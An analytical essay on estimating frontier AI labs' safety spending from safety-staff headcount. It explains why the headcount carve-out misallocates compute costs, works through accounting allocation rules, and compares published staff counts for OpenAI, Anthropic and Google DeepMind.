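# Whether safety teams' share of AI lab headcount equals their share of spending

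## How a staff ratio becomes a spending estimate

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and a few others. They spend money on staff, computing, and ordinary business costs such as offices, data, lawyers and sales. Labs use research compute to develop models and inference compute to run the finished ones, mostly to answer customers. Computing can cost more than everything else combined. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to The Indian Express, which relied on Reuters' review of the company's draft share prospectus.

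A model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, engineers run an enormous amount of text through it and repeatedly adjust the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A frontier training run is a large run that produces or substantially improves one of a lab's most capable models. Researchers also use research compute for the many smaller experiments and tests they carry out around these runs.

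Safety researchers study how AI models could cause harm and work to prevent it. One researcher may look for signs that a model pursues aims its developers never intended, while another builds filters that stop it from helping someone make a weapon. Some of this work costs little beyond a salary and office space, but some involves training models on the same computers that the lab's other teams use.

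A lab's headcount share is its number of safety staff divided by a stated staff total. Its spending share is the money it spends on safety work divided by a stated budget for the same period. Outsiders can work out the headcount share with some effort, but they usually want the spending share.

### Why outsiders estimate at all

None of these labs appears to publish what it spends on safety. Anthropic came closest to having to, because a company that sells shares to the public must disclose its finances, but The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for spending on safety research. Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*, which covers the same draft, says the company withheld its spending on "AI research", which would be a much larger omission. That is probably a loose paraphrase, since the same sentence goes on to discuss the share of computing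 that Anthropic devotes to safety, and both outlets took their information from Reuters.

Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on October 26, 2026. If that version or a later amendment includes a figure for safety spending, nobody will need to estimate it for Anthropic, but the other labs' spending would still have to be estimated.

Anthropic said in a blog post that safety accounted for 6% of its AI research and development computing in a sample week in July, according to The Indian Express. That is more than most outsiders have to work with, but it measures one week's computing rather than a year's spending, and it excludes salaries and the cost of serving customers.

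A donor deciding whether to pay for safety research outside the labs would want to know how much is done inside them, and a legislator considering a minimum level of safety spending needs to know the present level. According to the Indian Express account, the draft prospectus also warned investors that safety research competes with model development for computing, money and skilled researchers. Of these three, only the researchers can be seen publicly, through job titles and profile pages, so estimates tend to start from them.

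### The headcount carve-out

The most common way to get from people to money takes two lines:

Headcount share = safety staff ÷ total staff

Estimated safety spending = headcount share × total budget

The headcount carve-out estimates safety spending by multiplying a lab's total spending by the share of its staff who work on safety. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 50 work on safety, and spends $2 billion a year. Safety staff make up 5% of its headcount, so the estimate is 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million.

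Dividing the budget by the number of employees gives $2 million per employee, and multiplying that by the 50 safety employees gives the same $100 million. The carve-out therefore assigns each safety employee the company's average spending per employee. That average includes the whole budget, even the cost of the computing used to answer customers' questions.

The carve-out requires safety spending per safety team member to equal the company's average spending per employee. People who use it often defend it by saying that safety spending should scale roughly with the size of the safety team. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the two rates are equal, because spending could double every time the team doubles whether the rate is $500,000 a person or $5 million.

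This method is attractive because outsiders can use it without the lab's cooperation, counting staff from public profiles and taking the budget from press reports or a filing. But when the budget is large, small errors in the count produce large errors in the estimate. Each percentage point of headcount share corresponds to about $126 million of Anthropic's 2025 operating expenses, so estimates based on shares of 3% and 5% would differ by about $250 million, before any adjustment for what a safety researcher costs.

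### A count of 373 people

Many writers go from a staff ratio to a spending estimate without writing out the multiplication. In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, for example, Parmy Olson concluded from a rough estimate of the labs' safety staffing that investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" beside the money spent on making the systems more powerful.

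Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, produced the count behind the column. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of the column under another headline, describes how the count was made. Olson asked the labs for staff numbers, and they declined. Glass.ai then crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people who worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373, out of an estimated total of more than 11,000 employees. That makes the headcount share at most 3.4%, a figure the column doesn't state.

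Glass.ai defined safety staff broadly. It included people who align models with human values, keep the systems secure, or try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also looked at staff with titles as vague as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Bounty participants are mostly not employees, so any among the 373 raise the safety count without belonging in the total headcount. Including them would also be hard to reconcile with the column's description of the 373 as people who work on safety full time.

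The labs were more concerned that the estimates were too low. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson this, and all three again declined to supply better figures. Anthropic objected in particular to its own tally of 119, saying that its safety staff are spread across all its key teams rather than grouped in a single department. xAI did not reply. Olson concedes that the analysis probably misses some relevant staff. Because the labs withheld better figures, their objection gives little reason to discard the estimates, but it does identify a real weakness in counting by job title.

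Olson infers that spending on safety is small because the safety staff is small. She gives no budget or dollar figure, so strictly speaking she does not perform a carve-out. Her phrase "investment into safety-oriented roles" has two possible meanings. If it means the pay of the people in those roles, the comparison sets one group's payroll against a total that includes everyone's computing, and the ratio will be low for almost any team at a company that spends most of its money on computers. The phrase could also mean everything the lab spends on safety work. In that case, the 3.4% is relevant only if safety staff use about as much computing and other resources per person as their colleagues, and the column offers no evidence on whether they do.

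Olson later writes that "the real measure comes from where they put their money", but her evidence is again about people. She points out that one person was the primary author of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's 84-page set of moral guidelines for it. The number of authors is a fair indication of how much writing time the company paid for, but not of how much computing went into getting Claude to follow the text, which could easily cost more than the author.

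Her other example supports the argument even less. Olson uses DeepMind's work on protein folding, which brought Demis Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, to show that a small humanitarian project can bring a company a great deal of favourable attention. A core team of roughly a dozen people, or 0.3% of a workforce of about 4,000, did most of the work. Neither that percentage nor a safety team's share of headcount is enough to work out what the team's work cost, because neither accounts for the computing the team used.

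Olson may well be right that the labs spend little on safety, but the count supports only a claim about staffing. Estimating spending from it also requires an assumption about what the labs' other resources cost.

### Pricing the people instead

Another method is to multiply the number of safety staff by an assumed cost per person, without using the company's budget. The estimator normally starts with a typical salary and adds the cost of payroll taxes, health insurance, pensions, office space, travel and perhaps a little computing. Doubling the salary is a convenient rule of thumb, so a researcher paid $300,000 is assumed to cost $600,000.

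*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a survey of organisations that do technical safety research, lists 30 full-time equivalents at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. (Two half-time researchers make one full-time equivalent.) At an assumed $600,000 per person, the teams would cost $18 million and $9 million a year. At the same cost per person, Glass.ai's count of 373 people across four labs would come to about $224 million. That total is higher partly because Glass.ai covers more labs and partly because it defines safety work more broadly.

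Both methods multiply the number of safety staff by a cost per person, so any error in the count causes a proportional error in the estimate. The carve-out uses the company's average cost per person, including all computing, while the second method uses a salary with a mark-up.

The imaginary lab from earlier shows how this affects the result. Suppose its $2 billion is divided as in the second column of the table, and the assumed $600,000 per safety employee consists of $400,000 for pay and benefits, $200,000 for other costs, and nothing for computing.

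| Cost | Whole lab | Carve-out at 5% | Assumed cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | $400 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Research compute | $900 million | $45 million | $0 |
| Inference compute | $500 million | $25 million | $0 |
| Other costs | $200 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total | $2,000 million | $100 million | $30 million |

The two estimates differ by $70 million, all of it from computing. The carve-out divides the lab's computing evenly among its staff, so it assigns each of the 50 safety employees $900,000 of research compute and $500,000 of inference compute, whether or not they use it. The salary method assigns them none. Safety researchers probably use some research compute, so zero is too low, but the carve-out's $45 million isn't necessarily right. Its $25 million for inference compute is harder to defend, since most of that compute is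 used to serve customers and would be needed even without a safety team.

The salary method leaves out computing costs. An estimator could add them, but would need to know how much computing the safety staff use, which labs rarely disclose. Salaries are much easier to find out. Borrowing a mark-up on salaries from a nonprofit research group does not solve the problem either, because such a group pays for the modest experiments it can afford and does not fund frontier training runs.

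The gap may be wider at a real lab than in the example. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and made an operating loss of $693 million, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026), so its operating costs were about $17 billion. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives its headcount as about 5,300 at the end of September. Dividing costs by headcount gives roughly $3.2 million per employee for the half year, which is an annual rate more than ten times the salary-based figure of $600,000. The true average would have been higher, because the headcount is from a few months after the period the costs cover and the company was still hiring.

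The methods also give different results as a lab grows. Suppose the imaginary lab gains many new customers and its inference bill doubles to $1 billion, while its staff stays the same. The carve-out rises from $100 million to $125 million, although the safety team's work has not changed. Such growth is plausible. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Indian Express account of the public filing. Suppose instead that the safety team starts training its own models and uses $60 million of computing a year. The salary method still gives $30 million, because the team has the same 50 people on the same pay.

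## When the two shares are equal

The carve-out and the salary method imply different costs for a safety employee relative to everyone else at the lab. The cost ratio, r, is spending per safety employee divided by spending per other employee, with all costs included. Together, r and the headcount share determine the spending share exactly.

Suppose a lab has N employees, of whom a fraction h work on safety. The lab spends c dollars a year on each of the others, on average, and rc dollars on each safety employee. It therefore spends hN × rc on safety and (1 − h)N × c on everything else. The spending share, s, is the first amount divided by the sum of the two. N and c appear in every term, so they cancel:

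s = hr ÷ (hr + 1 − h)

If r is 1, the denominator, hr + 1 − h, equals 1, so s equals h. At a lab with both safety staff and other staff, no other value of r makes the two shares equal. Setting s equal to h and dividing both sides by h gives r = hr + 1 − h, which rearranges to r(1 − h) = 1 − h. Because h is less than 1, r has to be 1.

If safety teams make up 10% of headcount and the lab spends a quarter as much per safety employee as per other employee, safety's share of spending is 0.025 / 0.925, or 2.7%. On a $2 billion budget, that is $54 million, while the carve-out gives $200 million.

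The table below applies the formula to that 10% and to 3.4%, the upper limit from Glass.ai's count. The cost ratios are invented.

| Cost ratio (r) | Spending share if headcount share is 10% | Spending share if headcount share is 3.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 1/2 | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 18.2% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 30.8% | 12.3% |

When safety staff are a small part of the company, the formula's denominator is close to 1, so the spending share is roughly h times r. An error of a factor of two in r then causes an error of almost a factor of two in the estimated spending share, even if the staff count is accurate.

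The ratio r compares spending per safety employee with spending per employee for all employees outside safety, not only other researchers. Spending outside safety includes every cost that doesn't belong to safety, such as the computing that serves customers. A safety researcher and another researcher could have the same pay and use the same amount of computing, and r could still be well below 1 because the lab runs a large commercial service.

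### Working by cost category

A second version of the formula makes this easier to see. It splits the budget into categories and asks what part of each one goes to safety:

s = the sum, over all categories, of (the category's share of the budget × safety's share of that category)

In a hypothetical lab, safety staff make up 10% of employees. They account for 10% of both staff costs and other non-compute costs, but they use only 4% of the research compute and none of the inference compute.

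| Category | Share of budget | Safety's share of category | Contribution to spending share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 45% | 4% | 1.8% |
| Inference compute | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Staff | 20% | 10% | 2.0% |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 4.8% |

The spending share is 4.8%, less than half the headcount share. The two formulas are consistent, since these figures give a cost ratio of about 0.45.

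The carve-out is 5.2 percentage points too high here. Research compute accounts for 2.7 of those points, because it makes up 45% of the budget and safety staff use 4% of it rather than the 10% assumed in the carve-out. Inference compute accounts for the other 2.5. If safety staff used 10% of research compute, their share of spending would rise to 7.5%, still short of 10%. So evidence that safety researchers get as much compute as their colleagues would not be enough to justify the carve-out at a lab with many customers.

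### Choosing what to divide by

Accountants have the same problem whenever several activities share a cost. They try to divide it in proportion to an allocation base, which is a measure of what causes the cost or who benefits from it. The carve-out uses a single base, headcount, for the entire budget.

The US government has detailed rules on how contractors divide shared costs, partly to stop them from charging one contract for costs that belong to another. The rules are in the Cost Accounting Standards, in *Part 9904* of the federal regulations. Standard 418, on direct and indirect costs, ranks three ways to divide the cost of most shared services. A contractor should use a measure of the resources each activity consumes. If that is impractical, it should use a measure of the service's output. If neither is practical, it may use a surrogate, some other quantity that varies in proportion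 to the services received.

Headcount is usually a proxy when it is used to allocate costs. Standard 403, which covers head-office costs, allows the number of personnel as a base for allocating personnel administration costs. *1631.203-70 Allocation techniques*, a similar rule for insurers that cover federal employees, allows it too, but only "where this base varies in proportion to the services performed".

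Several of a lab's costs would pass that test. Payroll administration and office software with a per-user fee grow roughly with the number of staff. Office rent does too if everyone has a similar desk, although accountants would normally prefer to divide it by floor space. Floor space may itself need weighting. In one illustration in standard 418, a business weights its space by type because its warehouses, factories and offices cost different amounts per square foot. A lab that owned both offices and data centres would need to do something similar.

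Headcount is a poor base for dividing the cost of a cluster, a large group of linked computers that many researchers share. Suppose one researcher spends a week testing a finished model on 8 chips while another spends the same week training a new model on 800. Dividing the cost by headcount charges both projects the same amount, but dividing it by hours of chip use charges the second 100 times as much. Standard 403 lists machine time as a possible base for central data processing. UMBC's *Calculating Billing Rates*, a university's guide to charging for internal services, also includes processor time among its example units.

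An illustration in standard 402 is even closer to a lab's situation. A contractor normally divides its planning costs among contracts according to direct labour. It then bids for a contract that needs an unusual amount of planning for its size. To keep the division fair, the contractor may instead divide the costs by the number of planning documents it processes, as long as it does so for every contract. A team that trains large models similarly uses a lot of a cluster for its size, and dividing the cluster's costs by headcount would not reflect that.

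Standard 418 also stops contractors from pooling unlike costs. In one of its illustrations, a manufacturer puts the indirect costs of machining and assembly into a single pool. The manufacturer has to split the pool because the two activities relate differently to the contracts and dividing their costs separately would give a significantly different result. The carve-out mixes costs that have much less in common than machining and assembly do.

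The standard lets a contractor use an average cost per worker, which is close to assuming that r is 1, only if the workers are interchangeable or, if they do different jobs, work as an integral team or in a single unit with uniform output. Anthropic says its safety staff are spread across its teams, so it could argue that they qualify. If they work as closely with their colleagues as that suggests, an average rate of pay might be fair. But the standard allows this averaging only for labour, not for computers.

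Federal grant rules apply a similar principle. Under eCFR's *Subpart E—Cost Principles*, an organisation may charge a cost to a grant according to the "relative benefits received". These rules don't bind outsiders estimating a lab's safety spending, who also lack the internal records that contractors have. But the same reasoning applies to their estimates, because allocating a cost using a base that doesn't track it gives the wrong answer.

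Statisticians who measure national research efforts collect figures on people and money separately. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international guide to research statistics, has a chapter on each and treats the personnel figures as a complement to the spending figures. The two sets of figures don't cover the same people. The personnel count leaves out staff in a central computer department who support research indirectly, but research spending includes their pay. The personnel count also includes retired professors who continue their research unpaid, and they usually add nothing to labour costs. An institution could also spend a year's research money entirely on a new building, in which case its spending would tell us very little about how many researchers it had.

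The same manual offers the best official support for using headcount to divide computing costs. For computers and other fixed assets that an organisation uses for both research and other purposes, the OECD recommends splitting the purchase cost if the research share is unknown and no single use predominates. One method it suggests is to compare the number of research personnel using the facility with total personnel. Alternatives include time and floor space.

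An estimator could apply this method to safety research, but its conditions are hard to meet. Safety staff are a small minority at these labs, so the computers are almost certainly used mostly for other work. The method also counts only the research staff who use the facility, whereas the carve-out counts every safety employee, including policy specialists who never run training jobs.

### Could the errors cancel?

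The carve-out's errors could still offset one another. Safety staff may use little inference compute but more than their share of something else. Under the category formula, the errors offset only if the differences between safety's share of each category and its share of headcount, each multiplied by that category's share of the budget, add up to zero. In the invented budget, they add up to −5.2 points.

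The two shares would be equal if safety staff used 15.6% of research compute instead of 4% and nothing else changed. That would be about 1.7 times as much per person as the lab's other employees use. The ratio is less extreme than it looks, because those employees include salespeople and lawyers who use almost none, but 15.6% is still far from 4%. Higher pay for safety staff could not plausibly make the shares equal, because the 10% of staff who work on safety would have to receive 36% of all staff costs, about five times as much per person as everyone else. The defence therefore depends on how much research compute safety staff use, and an estimator needs evidence on that before claiming that the errors cancel.

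Errors in the count might also offset errors in the cost. Suppose an outsider finds only half of the safety staff at the lab in the example and puts the headcount share at 5%. On a $2 billion budget, the carve-out gives $100 million, close to the true figure of $96 million. This could happen, since three of the labs complained that Glass.ai's counts were too low. But the match would be luck, because the fraction of staff that an outsider misses has no particular connection to what those staff cost. Correcting the headcount share to 10% would double the estimate to $200 million, making it much less accurate.

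Combining data from several labs doesn't solve the problem either, because averaging only reduces errors that are as likely to be too high as too low. Inference costs push the estimate up at every lab with paying customers, since safety teams cause little of that spending.

The accounting rules allow for errors that cancel. Under standard 418, a contractor may keep different costs in one pool if dividing them separately would not materially change the result. To show this, the contractor has to compare the pooled result with the result of a separate division, or with a good estimate of it. An outsider who had the figures for that comparison would already have a better estimate than the carve-out.

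### Is an even split neutral?

The other main defence is that if outsiders can't tell whether a safety employee costs more or less than a colleague, treating the two alike seems like the neutral choice. This is similar to the principle of indifference in probability theory, under which a person gives equal probability to possibilities they have no reason to distinguish.

However, it isn't obvious whether to divide research compute evenly by employee or by team. Suppose the lab with a 10% headcount share has five research teams, one of which works on safety. An even split by employee gives safety 10% of the compute, and an even split by team gives it 20%. Someone who knows nothing about how the lab uses compute has no basis for choosing between them. Preferring the split by employee requires some reason to think that compute is divided in proportion to headcount, which is what's in doubt.

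Treating high and low cost ratios as equally likely doesn't make the headcount share the expected spending share either. Suppose an outsider thinks safety employees are equally likely to cost a quarter as much as their colleagues or four times as much. If they make up 10% of headcount, their share of spending is either 2.7% or 30.8%, so its expected value is 16.7%, not the carve-out's 10%. On a $2 billion budget, an honest estimate would be a range from $54 million to $615 million.

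This defence also fails for inference compute, because outsiders can tell that most of it is not a safety cost. If safety's share of inference compute is set to zero and its share of everything else stays at 10%, its share of spending in the invented budget falls to 7.5%. An even split is neutral only for costs about which the estimator has no such information.

The federal standards don't simply use headcount, even for costs that nobody can trace to a particular activity. Standard 403 has a formula for dividing the cost of running a company as a whole, such as the cost of the chief executive's office, among its divisions. Contractors must first trace as many costs as they practically can, and must use the formula if the remaining costs are large relative to revenue. The formula averages each division's shares of payroll, revenue and capital. A safety team that counted as a division and had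 10% of the payroll, no revenue and 4% of the capital would be assigned 4.7% of these costs.

The grant rules in eCFR are more permissive. An organisation has to divide a cost according to benefit if it can work out the proportions without undue effort. If it can't, because the work is too closely interrelated, it may use "any reasonable documented basis". Headcount might qualify for a training run that serves both safety and product work, although there are other ways to divide such a cost. For most of its computing, however, a lab can record which team ran which job, and Anthropic must have had some way of attributing its computing to arrive at its 6% figure for safety. Outsiders don't have these records, which is a reason to give a wider range but not to think that the costs follow headcount.

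## Who is counted as safety staff

The examples so far have assumed a value for h, the headcount share in the formula. To calculate h for a real lab, an outsider has to decide which jobs count as safety jobs and which employees to include in the total. Different choices give very different answers. Published counts of OpenAI's safety staff, for example, range from about 15 people to 650.

### Which jobs are safety jobs

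At least seven groups have some claim to be safety staff.

| Group | What they do | Why a count may leave them out |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability researchers | Study how to make models act as their developers intend, and how models work internally | Almost every count includes them |
| Dangerous-capability evaluators | Test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computers | They may belong to a general testing team |
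| Misuse safeguards staff | Build filters and monitoring that block harmful requests | Their work resembles product engineering |
| Trust and safety staff | Handle fraud, abuse and users in danger | They often work in customer operations |
| Security staff | Protect models and computers from theft and intrusion | Any large technology company needs them |
| Policy staff | Write rules for models' behaviour or deal with governments | They do no technical research, and some of them lobby |
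| Part-time contributors | Do safety work alongside other engineering | Their job titles don't mention safety |

Trust and safety is one of the harder groups to classify. OpenAI's job advertisement *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* describes teams that protect users and the company from abuse, fraud, scams and breaches of regulation. OpenAI lists the job under User Operations. Someone worried about harm to ChatGPT's users would count these teams as safety staff, but someone worried about AI escaping human control probably wouldn't, because work such as fraud prevention isn't specific to AI and is also done at banks.

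Some of the people doing this work may not be employees. Another job advertisement, for OpenAI's *Operations Enablement Program Manager*, lists "vendor performance" among the concerns of a role that supports human review, which suggests that outside companies do some of the reviewing. A staff count would miss those companies' workers, although OpenAI's payments to the companies are part of its spending.

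A broader definition of safety staff changes both the headcount share and the cost ratio. Suppose the imaginary lab's 50 safety staff are all researchers and cost $1.6 million each including computing, or $80 million in total. If an estimator also counts 50 content reviewers, who cost $300,000 each, measured safety spending rises by less than a fifth, to $95 million. But the headcount share doubles from 5% to 10%, so the carve-out also doubles, from $100 million to $200 million. An estimator therefore can't take h from a broad count and r from a study of researchers alone.

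### Four counts for OpenAI

One of the lowest figures for OpenAI comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work, and AGI safety means keeping such systems from causing a catastrophe. Kokotajlo left in April 2024, four months before the article, so he was partly describing events after his departure. The 16 excludes other employees who, Goldman notes, worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing models.

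The figure of about 200 has a much better source, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board. He gave it in May 2026 while testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) reports that he described teams for safety systems, preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations. Safety systems covers guardrails and evaluations, and model policy writes the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The Verge's list doesn't mention security or user operations, so a definition as broad as Glass.ai's could give a higher number.

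The largest figure, 650 for OpenAI in December 2025, is unverified. It comes from Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI — Safety Researchers*, and the site could not confirm it in a March 2026 check. The cited source says that safety team numbers "weren't disclosed". It mentions about 1,000 employees who received retention bonuses, but they worked across applied engineering, scaling and safety, and the total doesn't show how many were in safety. OpenAI might have 650 safety staff under some definition, but an estimator shouldn't use the number without better evidence.

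The table below divides each count by 4,500, OpenAI's approximate headcount in March 2026 according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026). That is a weak source, and the counts come from different years, so the percentages only illustrate how much the choice of count matters. The first row is from the 2025 survey of the safety research field.

| Count | Whom it covers | Share of 4,500 staff |
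|---|---|---|
| 15 (2025) | Full-time technical safety researchers | 0.3% |
| About 16 (August 2024) | Staff working on AGI safety | 0.4% |
| About 200 (May 2026) | Several safety teams, including policy and investigations | 4.4% |
| 650 (December 2025) | "Safety researchers", unverified | 14.4% |

Even without the unverified figure, the highest count is 13 times the lowest. For every $1 billion of OpenAI's budget, the carve-out would assign safety about $3 million using the first row and $44 million using the third. The increase from 16 to 200 does not show that OpenAI expanded its safety staff, because Kokotajlo and Kolter counted different people.

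The total headcount also goes out of date quickly. Intelligibberish reports that OpenAI planned to employ 8,000 people by the end of 2026. If OpenAI reached that number and still had 200 safety staff, their share of headcount would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The same field survey lists 30 full-time equivalents at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. Its author estimated the lab figures from published research agendas and results, and included only teams that worked full time on technical safety or interpretability. A separate table covers governance, with ten people each at OpenAI and DeepMind and no entry for Anthropic. Adding the governance staff raises OpenAI's count from 15 to 25.

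One reader was surprised that the survey's figures for Anthropic and DeepMind were so small. The author replied that they could be underestimates, partly because the labs were growing fast, and that many other employees might sometimes work on safety. Another reader objected that the survey counted people at safety organisations and so missed safety work done elsewhere. The author agreed, saying the survey would leave out a researcher who splits their time between testing models on ordinary benchmarks and developing alignment methods, but was considering an "other" category to reduce the problem. The survey's figures for the labs are best treated as rough minimums.

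Using a broader definition, Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, about three times the survey's figure. Mint reports that Anthropic told Olson even this count "materially understates" the number of people "whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI". That wording suggests a separate definition, which would include a security engineer who guards a model against theft but not a product engineer who spends one afternoon a week on safety. Anthropic didn't say how many people met that definition.

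Anthropic's total workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which cites the company's share filing. Dividing 119 by 5,300 gives 2.2%, but Olson published the 119 figure in March. If the workforce grew at a steady percentage rate between those two dates, it was about 3,100 in mid-March, and the share was 3.8%. In that case, the six-month mismatch in dates would lower the estimate by more than 40%.

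DeepMind told Olson that it had "an extensive team" contributing to safety across the company but gave no number, and her column includes no separate Glass.ai count for it. The survey's 30 researchers would be 0.75% of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 staff, or 1% with the ten governance staff included. Kolter's testimony about OpenAI is the closest any of the three labs has come to an official count of its safety staff.

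### The whole company or the research staff

Safety staff make up a smaller share of the whole company than of research staff, and the gap widens when a lab hires salespeople. In March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson analysed the labs' open jobs for the research group Epoch AI in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026). Sales and related roles made up 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Research roles made up 12% and 7%. Denain and Hutcheson warn that vacancies don't show who already works at a company, and that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. But if hiring follows this pattern, safety's share of the whole company will fall even if safety teams grow as fast as other research teams.

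Suppose 250 of the imaginary lab's 1,000 employees are research staff, including 40 of its 50 safety staff. The other ten safety staff work on policy or on trust and safety.

| | Whole company | Research staff |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 50 | 40 |
| Staff total | 1,000 | 250 |
| Headcount share | 5% | 16% |
| Matching budget | $2,000 million | $1,050 million |
| Estimated safety spending | $100 million | $168 million |

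The research budget is the lab's $900 million of research compute plus $600,000 in pay and other costs for each of the 250 research staff. The second estimate is higher because it divides research compute among 250 people instead of 1,000. It also leaves out the ten safety staff who are not researchers. At $600,000 each, they would add $6 million.

Comparing safety staff only with other research staff takes salespeople out of the average, which makes it easier to defend the assumption that safety staff cost the same as their colleagues. But safety researchers may still use less computing than other researchers.

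Only 40 of the 50 safety staff are among the 250 researchers, and those 40 make up 16% of the total, not 20%. Multiplying that 16% by the whole $2 billion gives $320 million, which overstates safety spending because the $2 billion includes the cost of serving customers.

Now suppose the lab hires 250 salespeople at $600,000 each and changes nothing else. Safety's share of the research staff stays at 16%, but its share of all staff falls to 4%. The budget rises to $2.15 billion, so the whole-company estimate of safety spending drops from $100 million to $86 million, even though actual safety spending hasn't changed.

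The choice of total also affects comparisons between labs. Denain and Hutcheson note that Google's existing sales organisation sells DeepMind's models, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI employ their own salespeople. If all three labs had identical research teams, safety staff would make up a larger share of DeepMind's headcount because the people who sell its models work elsewhere in Google. Using research staff as the total would make this comparison fairer, but they are harder to count from outside because vague job titles often don't show whether someone does research.

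### Staff who split their time or change teams

Post-training covers the stages that follow pretraining, including reinforcement learning. An engineer there might spend two days a week writing refusal data (examples that teach a model when to turn down a request) and three days making the model better at spreadsheets. A count by job title would probably record this engineer as zero safety staff, and a generous count as one. Counting full-time equivalents gives 0.4. If the imaginary lab had 40 such engineers in addition to its 50 safety staff, the same work and the same total spending would produce a headcount share of 5%, 9% or 6.6%, and the carve-out would give $100 million, $180 million or $132 million.

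Counting full-time equivalents is the most sensible of these options, and the labs' descriptions of their work support it. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says its methods for assessing risk span pretraining, post-training, product development and policy. But someone has to decide how much of each person's time to count. One batch of refusal data may teach a model both to refuse requests about weapons and to stop refusing harmless ones. The second aim is mainly to keep customers happy, and the engineer working on the data may not be able to say how the hours divide between the two.

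When a lab dissolves a safety team, its safety headcount and its safety spending can change by different amounts. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, after the team's two leaders resigned in May 2024. By the end of that year, it was dissolving its AGI Readiness team too. Members of both teams could look for other jobs at OpenAI, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Suppose 20 researchers from such a team join product groups. If they continue the same research under new titles, a count by title falls by 20 even though the lab spends as much on safety as before. If they instead work on product features but still list "safety" on their profiles, safety spending falls and a count based on those profiles doesn't change.

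Some of the work of OpenAI's dissolved safety teams probably continued elsewhere in the company, and some probably ended. Kolter testified that other teams were doing some of the dissolved teams' research, and Goldman reported that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. But Campbell saw no opening for the work she wanted to do and left.

A change in reporting lines can make safety staff harder to count even if everyone keeps the same job. In 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became VP of Research and Safety. Chen wrote that it was important for safety work to be "integrated with frontier-model development", according to The Next Web. Integration makes it harder to tell safety staff apart from other researchers. Counting everyone under Glaese would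 include too many people, while looking for a separate safety department might find too few.

Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in August 2026, more than the 119 safety staff Glass.ai counted at the company. Counting all of these engineers as safety staff would raise the safety share of Anthropic's 5,300 staff from 2.2% to 5.1%, but few definitions would include them all. Security work could reasonably count, since a stolen model could be used to cause harm. Reliability work mostly keeps the service running, though, and privacy is a legal duty for any company that holds customers' data.

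The transfer would barely change Anthropic's total spending, because the engineers already worked there. If all 150 counted as safety staff, safety spending would rise by their pay and the cost of whatever else they used. At $600,000 each, that is $90 million a year. The carve-out would instead add about $960 million, because Anthropic's costs in the first half of 2026 work out to roughly $6.4 million per employee per year. Most of that average is spending on computing, which would not move with the engineers.

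### Counting publications instead

An analysis from January 2026 measured what share of the labs' publications were about safety, instead of counting staff. It covered 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 posts on Anthropic's, and 233 papers in DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. The analyst used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate from each title how likely the publication was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The analyst then sorted the publications into safety and non-safety and fitted a trend for each company.

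Safety's share rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind, but fell clearly at Anthropic. The analyst thought a reader judging only by recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI about equal, despite their different reputations. The 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so the ranking is uncertain. The analyst also suggested that Anthropic might be doing as much safety research as before while its product teams published more.

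Readers pointed out that Anthropic puts many safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which the analysis didn't cover. This could account for some of the apparent decline. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its main language models, which lowers the share of its publications that are about safety.

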